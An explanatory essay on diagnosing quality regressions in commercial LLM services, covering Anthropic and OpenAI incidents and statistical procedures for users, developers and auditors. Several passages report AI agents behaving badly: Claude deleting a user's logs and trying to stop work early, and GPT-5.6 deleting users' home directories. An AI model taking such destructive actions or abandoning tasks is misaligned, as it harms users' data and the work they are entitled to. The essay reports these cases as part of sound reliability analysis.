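On 5 August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's account of the incident, reports that the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A change in load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

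Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One was a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to the wrong token, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained syntax errors. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

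The other fault was in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip. Before drawing a token, the serving software discards very unlikely ones, and it used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely ones. A code change triggered an existing compiler bug that sometimes made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and that switching on debugging tools could change the result. An engineer who reran a prompt after a bad answer might well have got a good one and blamed the first on sampling noise.

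Users noticed the problems first. Anthropic says that complaints in early August were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that it began investigating late that month, when reports became more frequent and persistent. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, announced the first two fixes on 9 September and thanked users for detailed reports.

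The company's evaluations had not detected the decline that users described. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, which made bad answers harder to examine. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed contradictory.

### How an average hides a fault

Suppose a fault affects a fraction f of requests and lowers the success rate on those requests by d. The average success rate then falls by f × d, and the number of runs needed to detect the fall is roughly proportional to 1/(fd)². If the fault affects half as many requests, a test needs about four times as many runs to detect it.

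The table assumes a normal success rate of 80% and a d of 20 percentage points, which is a guess and not a figure from Anthropic. It uses separate batches of tasks, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average (points) | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | about 80 |
| 16% | 3.2 | about 2,600 |
| 0.8% | 0.16 | about 980,000 |

Running the same tasks before and after helps, but not enough. If results flip as often as in *WatchPoint*, a one-sided paired test needs about 700 tasks to detect the regression at a 16% share and 280,000 at 0.8%. The 16% share lasted only an hour. At 0.8%, even a test with 280,000 tasks could fail in practice, because a busy day might easily shift the whole score by more than 0.16 points.

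Testing each group of servers separately removes the dilution, so about 80 runs on the faulty servers and 80 elsewhere would be enough. If a tester can't choose the server but can see which one answered, collecting 80 runs from the faulty 0.8% takes about 10,000 requests, roughly a hundredth of the number in the table. Outsiders usually can't see which server answered, so in most cases only the provider can run this test.

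### When one user's complaint is right

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Anthropic reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Conflicting reports from Claude Code users and Vertex AI customers could therefore both be accurate.

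Suppose, as an extreme case, that each user stays on the same server all week. A million users each set 20 tasks a day, and 8,000 of them (0.8%) are on a faulty server that lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. The success rate across all users falls by only 0.16 percentage points, but those 8,000 people average eight failures a day instead of four.

After one day, about 4,700 people on faulty servers have had at least eight failures, but about 32,000 people on healthy servers have too, through bad luck. Only 13% of the people with such a bad day are therefore on a faulty server. After five days, about 7,700 people on faulty servers and 3,100 on healthy ones have had at least 32 failures in 100 tasks, so the share on faulty servers has risen to 71%. Persistent failures are much better evidence of a fault than one bad day, although Anthropic's real routing was probably less persistent than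 in this example.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The faults that Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 were in the harness of Claude Code and related products, not in the API. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Boris Cherny says a dialog announced the change and let users opt out.

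Internal tests had detected this regression, showing slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Anthropic misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, though most kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude continued to work but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line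 sessions, even in the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

By deleting the reasoning, this bug also forced Anthropic's servers to reprocess text they could otherwise have reused, which the company believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Reprocessing is easier to measure than forgetfulness, so a sudden rise in it might have revealed the fault without anyone judging the model's answers.

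The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final response. Weeks of testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

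Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or evaluations it used. If the drop was 3 percentage points and 10% of tasks flipped, a one-sided paired test with 100 tasks would have detected it only about 24% of the time. It would have needed about 690 tasks for 80% power. Searching many evaluations for a drop also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5% error rate, you would expect about one false alarm per model. The chance of any evaluation giving a false alarm for both models would be only about 5%, so the agreement between the two models makes the drop more believable.

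InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls the three changes overlapping. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two overlapped, and none was active between 10 and 16 April. If these changes explained all the complaints, users' logs should show a recovery that week.

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March and published its explanation on 23 April, about seven weeks after the first change. In LeadDev, a technology executive criticised the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that some users had cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies.

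### The audit of 6,852 sessions

Stella Laurenzo's complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions on GitHub. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates it to 2 April. The complaint's counts of sessions and tool calls match those in Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis that Claude wrote from Vanik's logs of four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April.

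| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are large changes in behaviour, and reading less before editing is a plausible cause of bad code. Two of the faults Anthropic confirmed, the lower default effort and the repeated deletion of reasoning, began during the period the logs cover.

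Cherny also read five transcripts from another user who had complained. The sessions requested high effort throughout, but the model did no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Its answers were correct on turns with deep reasoning. The user picked these five transcripts because they went wrong, so they can't show how common the problem was. But they support the audit's central idea, and they point to the February change that let the model set its own amount of reasoning.

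The audit's explanation for the decline is weaker. According to the audit, the regression coincided precisely with Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users. But its figures better fit Cherny's reply, in the Hacker News discussion *Issue*, that this changed only the display. The audit estimates the length of hidden reasoning from a data field attached to each block. The median length of the reasoning had already fallen from about 2,200 characters at the start of the logs to 560 in the first five days of March, when nearly all the reasoning was still visible. It was 600 once all of it was hidden.

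Vanik also changed how he worked. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects, and his monthly API requests rose from about 1,500 to 119,000. The percentages in the table imply only about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the last. Because the early edits come from so few sessions, they provide much less information than 1,160 independent edits would.

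The baseline was unstable from week to week. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January and 6.3 the following week, before any of the Claude Code changes cited as causes by Anthropic or in the audit. Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 in February, so the January sessions must have used an older model. Claude deleted most of Vanik's January logs.

The audit's count of Claude's attempts to stop early is very weak evidence of a regression. A script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point" flagged 173 attempts after 8 March and none before. But Vanik apparently wrote the script after the trouble started, and he added each phrase in response to a particular incident. A fair comparison would search the February transcripts for the same phrases and divide each period's count by the amount of work done.

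The audit is good evidence that something changed in how Claude worked on these projects. It can't show how much of the change came from Anthropic, and it is weak evidence about users with shorter or simpler tasks. The audit also estimated that, compared with evenings and nights, Claude reasoned more during American working hours in March, which doesn't support the popular claim that Claude is worst during those hours.

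### OpenAI's investigations of Codex

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex grew around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, although staff experience and the main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. In October, OpenAI assigned a team to propose possible causes and test them one by one. On 31 October, the company reported that it had found several smaller problems, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

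OpenAI engineers modelled how user retention varied with the server, software version, time of day and other factors, and separately ran evaluations on each type of machine. Both methods gave some indication that certain older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. The separate evaluations matter because a statistical model with that many factors could easily link one of them to retention by chance.

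Long conversations caused another problem. When a conversation nearly fills the model's input limit, Codex has the model write a summary and continue from that. Evaluations confirmed that performance falls as these summaries accumulate within a session, and a growing share of sessions used them. Users' average results could therefore get worse over several weeks without any new fault.

OpenAI also found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. It made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean, and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Detecting a 0.25-point fall in an 80% success rate would take about 400,000 runs of each version. Searching for unexpected alphabets would take far fewer sessions. If 0.25% of sessions contain such a switch, a sample of 1,200 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The same search could have found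 the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers.

OpenAI's investigation apparently missed at least one bug. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, reports that a security measure in the Codex program introduced the bug in version 0.43, released on 1 October. OpenAI's evaluations in October covered every version from 0.40 onwards but did not reveal it. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce the bug. A fix followed the next day, 100 days after the release.

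In the next confirmed case, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, acknowledged reports on 15 May 2026 that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes his announcement the next day that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" a decline over about 48 hours. OpenAI published no full explanation, so outsiders don't know what the issues were, how many people they affected or whether they accounted for the whole decline.

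### User reports as a detector

In these cases, users often noticed a problem before the companies' tests detected it. Willison (2026), who had earlier warned that such complaints are often unfounded, accepted that the Claude Code complaints were "grounded in real problems". But the confirmed cases don't show how reliable complaints are in general, because complaints that come from rising standards or bad luck rarely lead to a public report.

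The public record also makes internal tests look worse than they are. Suppose a company introduces 20 faults in a year. Its tests catch 15 before release, users notice three of the others, and nobody notices the last two. The public record will then contain only the three faults users found, although the tests caught three-quarters of the total.

Faults that affect a small share of requests are also hard to detect from user reports. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks. Complaints became persistent enough to prompt an investigation only in late August, around the time two more faults appeared and the routing error spread to more requests.

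Linking each user report to the server that produced the answer makes reports much more informative. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally leads to a report, and three in 1,000 do on faulty servers. If a service has a million requests a day and 0.8% go to faulty servers, total reports rise from 1,000 to 1,016, well within the normal variation of about 32. On the faulty servers alone, they rise from 8 to 24, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 days. OpenAI built this kind of link into Codex's feedback command in October 2025, and its engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

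A few detailed reports can be enough evidence of a rare but serious failure. In July 2026, Willison quoted Sottiaux's explanation of a "handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most occurred when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox, and the model deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. An average benchmark score would be very unlikely to reveal such rare failures.

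### What the companies promised

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its production systems, and better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. It also replaced the approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the plan relied on more evaluations when the compiler bug needed ordinary software tests. His objection seems fair, since dilution would not affect a direct test of the faulty operation.

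In April 2026, Anthropic said it had immediately confirmed that the API and the software that runs its models were working properly, which may reflect the better monitoring it had promised. But its evaluations had again failed at first to reproduce users' complaints, this time because the faults were in the harness.

The company then promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It would also test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually. OpenAI had moved all its staff to the public set-up of Codex six months earlier and promised a permanent team to monitor its performance. The quick response in May 2026 is consistent with that promise, though a sudden fault is easier to notice than a gradual decline.

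A gradual release helps only if the company compares users who have the change with users who don't. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first in 2025, and those trials didn't reveal the three faults. Broader evaluations would probably have caught the length limit, but not the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, unless one of them included a long idle period.

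## Confirming an alarm and finding its cause

When real regressions are rare, most alarms are false, even from a good test. Suppose a real regression occurs in 2% of weeks, which is close to the rate at which Chauvin and colleagues found changes of any kind in their first field study. Suppose also that a weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. In 1,000 weeks, the test detects 16 of the 20 regressions and raises 49 false alarms in the other 980 weeks, so only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%, are correct.

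### What a second alarm adds

Before the test, the odds of a regression are 1 to 49. An alarm is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely with a regression as without one, so it raises the odds to 16 to 49, a probability of 25%. A second alarm on fresh, independent data multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 49, a probability of 84%. If the second test raises no alarm, the 16 to 49 odds are instead multiplied by 0.20/0.95, and the probability of a regression drops to 6%.

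Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, apply the same reasoning to tests of website changes. About 8% of ideas worked at Airbnb's search team, and assuming 80% power, they estimate that 26% of the team's significant improvements were false. At 20% power, the figure rises to 59%. They recommend repeating any test that gives a surprising result.

A weak test also tends to overestimate the size of the regressions it detects. Suppose a regression lowers the success rate by 5 points and the test has a standard error of 5 points. The test will detect the drop only 26% of the time, and when it does, the measured drop will average about 11 points. A developer should therefore design the second test to detect a smaller drop than the first one measured.

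A second alarm is weaker evidence of a regression if the two tests share a source of error. A common mistake is to collect new results but compare them with the same baseline run. If that run scored high by chance, both comparisons will show a drop. When the baseline and new runs are the same size, the chance that a second false alarm follows a first is 24% instead of 5%, and the probability of a regression after two alarms is only about 53%.

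A lasting cause outside the system, such as a stricter judge or harder tasks, is worse because it will trigger the second alarm too. If half of all false alarms have such a cause, a second alarm raises the probability of a regression only from 25% to 33%. More data won't distinguish these causes from a regression, so the developer has to rule them out directly.

### Running both versions at the same time

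Comparing this week's results with last week's mixes the effect of a new version with everything else that changed. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, calls time one of the biggest sources of change in the measurements. It recommends giving the new version a small share of live traffic while the old version serves the rest.

With a test set, a developer can run both versions on each task within a few minutes of each other, in random order. Running them together largely cancels the effect of daily conditions. If those conditions shift the score with a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing one day with another adds an error with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which running more tasks would not remove. The order should be random because the second run may benefit from files that the first has already downloaded.

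How much a model's performance varies with the time of day and day of the week is uncertain. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent a pinned version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for three months. They found no lasting drift but reported daily and weekly cycles that explained 20% of the variance, with a 14-point gap between peak and trough.

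Their evidence for the cycles is weak. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale, so chance alone would give averages of ten answers a standard deviation of 0.082. The published figures imply about 0.083, which leaves very little variation for cycles to explain. They also found six peaks, but they tested about 88 frequencies at the 5% level, which would produce about four by chance. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend, but its average results stayed about the same over five days. Running both versions at the same time makes it unnecessary to settle whether the cycles are real.

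Google warns that two versions often share servers and other infrastructure, so a fault can affect both. If both versions score equally, but below the old baseline, the new version probably didn't cause the drop, and the developer should check what they share.

### When the old version is gone

Users and auditors often can't run the old version, so the simplest replacement is its saved outputs. They can mix old and new answers in random order and have the same judge grade them all, which removes any effect of a changed judge. But the old answers come from a different time, when the servers may have been more or less busy.

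A developer can use an open-weight model as a control by keeping a copy of its weights and running it through the same harness, tasks and grader in both periods. If the control drops as much as the commercial model, the cause is probably something they share. Subtracting the control's change from the commercial model's change adds the control's noise to the result. If both models' task results flip equally often, detecting a given drop takes twice as many tasks as without the control.

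A pinned version from the same provider is a closer control because it may run on the same servers. If an alias gets worse while the pinned version doesn't, the provider may have pointed the alias to a different model. The provider can still change the software around the pinned version, so it isn't a perfect control. When a provider announces a retirement date, the developer should run the old version, its replacement and the control together while all three are available.

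### When the judge has changed

When a language model grades a product's answers, the score may fall because the product got worse or because the grading model changed. Li proposes distinguishing the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already rated.

In Li's design, a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample. An e-process watches for a fall in the strong judge's scores. After every fifth answer, the current strong judge also rescores one anchor chosen at random. The monitor records the gap between the two ratings,

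gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2,

which always lies between 0 and 1. If people rated an answer 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.70, the gap is 0.475. If a stricter judge later gives it 0.55, the gap is 0.40. A second e-process bets that the average gap has moved up or down since monitoring began.

A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move the average gap. Because the human ratings stay the same, the team doesn't strictly need them to detect the change. They are useful afterwards for deciding whether the new judge's scores are closer to the human ratings than the old judge's were.

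The monitor combines the two alarms using a waiting period of W answers:

- If neither alarm goes off, it reports no change.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or no more than W answers after it, it blames the judge.
- If the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W answers, it blames the product.

Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the 300th. For the new judge version, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For the stricter prompt, Li told the original judge to reserve top marks for flawless work. Li used 200 anchors, and the stricter-prompt results here use a W of 300.

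| What changed | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Product only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The rolling z-test that gave false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams of assistant answers did little better on the summaries, at 67%.

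The result for the new judge version tests detection more than attribution. The new judge was more lenient, and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so the change could hardly have led it to blame the product. The stricter prompt is a harder test of attribution. With a W of 50 instead of 300, the monitor wrongly blamed the product in 29 of the 120 streams of assistant answers. The product had also got worse in half of the 120 streams. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable, but a team that gets this verdict still has to check the product.

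The number of anchors strongly affects how well the monitor detects a change in the judge. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 answers, it detected the new judge version in only 7% of streams. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, this smaller set-up wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of assistant answers. Even with 200 anchors, the monitor took about 500 answers to detect the new version. A team could probably find the cause sooner by rescoring all the anchors as soon as the main alarm goes off, which would take 200 judge calls.

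The anchors pool all topics, so they might not reveal a change that affects only how the judge grades code. People's standards can also change, which makes the old ratings a poor reference. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when the cases it grades change. A fixed anchor set can't detect this because it contains only old cases. Having people rate a small sample of recent answers each month would help.

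### Testing the other suspects

To test any other possible cause, the developer swaps one component and keeps everything else the same. For example, *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares harnesses using the same tasks, model, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds.

| Suspect | Swap | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Run last month's tasks on today's system | The old tasks pass as often as before |
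| Harness version | Run the old release with the current model | The old release does better |
| Gateway translation | Send the same requests straight to the provider | Direct requests do better |
| Serving | Run the same model on another host | The other host does better |
| Weights | Load the old weights into the current serving software | The old weights do better |

Five swaps at a 5% false-alarm rate have a 23% chance of producing at least one false lead. The developer can check a lead by putting the suspected component back and seeing whether the fault returns.

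Conversation length is part of the task mix. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, models received math problems piece by piece. GPT-4o mini solved 33 of 48 when its own earlier replies stayed in the conversation, and 43 when it saw only the user's messages. If a model fails a task but then succeeds several times in a fresh conversation with the same information, the original conversation is a more likely cause than a change in the model.

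**Harness version.** Coding agents often update themselves, so a user may not notice that the harness has changed. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that OpenCode averaged 18 releases a week and OpenAI's Codex 12. They ran 35 releases of a third agent, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 tasks, twice each. The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no clear trend.

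Much of that range is probably noise. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, which implies a standard error of 2.5 points per release. With that much noise, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically range from about 25% to 36%. Some releases probably did differ in quality, but by less than 16 points. The evidence that token use rose is much stronger. The average went from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

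In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that swapping the harness typically flipped 13% of results on 45 hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the old harness, while swapping the model flipped 26%. A year-old release of Claude Code scored within one task of the current release.

But some combinations of model and harness did much worse. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed two other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on about 445 tasks. It didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. The harness can also matter more when the context window is short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a short context window and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. A developer should therefore test the old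 and new releases with the model in use, since results from another model may not carry over.

If the old release does better, the developer can test the release halfway between the two and keep halving the range. Five comparisons are enough for 32 releases, but one wrong result leads the developer to search the wrong half. If each comparison is right 80% of the time, all five will be right only 33% of the time, so each comparison needs more runs than it would on its own. Within a release, the developer can remove changes one at a time, as Anthropic did with lines of Claude Code's system prompt.

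**Gateway translation.** Many developers reach models through a gateway that converts requests from one company's format to another's. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined 685 translated requests from a synthetic test suite. In 127 (18.5%), the translator silently changed or lost information that the new format could have preserved. The requests still looked valid, so ordinary checks would not have caught these errors.

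One translator dropped the flag that marks a tool's result as an error. In a test designed around that flag, two Gemini models behaved as intended in 30 of 30 runs with it and in none without it. The developer can find such faults without statistics by comparing a request saved before and after translation. Running each version about 30 times can then show whether a missing field greatly changes the model's behaviour.

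**Serving and weights.** With an open-weight model, a developer can check that the weights are identical and run them on another host. If the results differ, the cause is the serving software, its settings or the hardware. With a closed model, the developer may be able to test the model through a second cloud company, but can't confirm that both companies run the same weights. One-token probes can show that the endpoint changed, but not which part of it changed. Only the provider can load the old weights into the current software, so outsiders usually can't tell a change in the weights from a change in serving.

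### A procedure for one user

This takes an afternoon, plus 40 typical requests and their first answers, saved while the model still seemed fine.

1. Write down the symptom, the date and the app's version number. If the app has just updated, try the previous version where possible.
2. Retry a few failed tasks three times each in fresh conversations.
3. Send 20 of the saved requests again, with the same settings, and compare old and new answers without knowing which is which.
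4. If the old answer wins at least 15 times, repeat the comparison with the other 20 requests.

This comparison has a 2.1% false-alarm rate and 62% power to detect a large decline. If the initial chance of a regression is 2%, one alarm raises it to 38% and a second raises it to 95%. The user can then reasonably say that answers to this kind of request have got worse on their account, but not why. Fewer than 15 wins would rule out only a very large decline.

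### A procedure for a developer with logs and a test set

1. Set aside runs that failed because of outages, and have the current judge rescore about 200 saved answers. If their scores have fallen too, the judge has changed.
2. Compare success rates in the logs separately for each type of task and length of conversation.
3. Run the old and new set-ups on the same tasks, close together and in random order. If 11.5% of tasks flip, as in *WatchPoint*, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 280 tasks, and a 2-point drop about 1,800.
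4. If the drop is significant, repeat the test with different tasks and new runs of both set-ups.
5. Swap the harness, gateway and host one at a time, using at least as many tasks for each swap.
6. Restore the suspected component, then remove it again, to see whether the fault follows it.

These steps can support a specific conclusion, such as that the model's success rate on the company's tasks is about five percentage points lower with one harness release than with the previous one. If no swap restores the old score but a pinned version or saved results confirm the drop, the developer can conclude that the fault is probably on the provider's side. If the drop isn't significant, its confidence interval shows how large a regression the test could have missed.

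### A procedure for an outside auditor

1. Before monitoring starts, publish the tasks, the smallest drop that matters and the rule for raising an alarm. To stop the provider from preparing for the test, publish only a hash of the tasks and release the tasks later.
2. Save a week of answers from the endpoint and from an open-weight control model on the auditor's own machine.
3. Run a cheap probe for changes every hour or day.
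4. After an alarm, repeat the probe with new prompts and a second account, spread over a week.
5. If the change persists, run the full task set again on both models. Have one judge grade the old and new answers together in random order.
6. Send the results to the provider and ask for an explanation before publishing them.

A public accusation needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, 80% power and a 2% prior chance of a regression, an alarm is correct 94% of the time. If both models' results flip on 11.5% of tasks, detecting a 5-point drop relative to the control at that false-alarm rate and power takes about 1,400 tasks on each model in each period. A positive result supports the claim that the endpoint got worse at these tasks between two dates. The auditor would need the provider's records to say whether the provider changed the weights, or did so on purpose.
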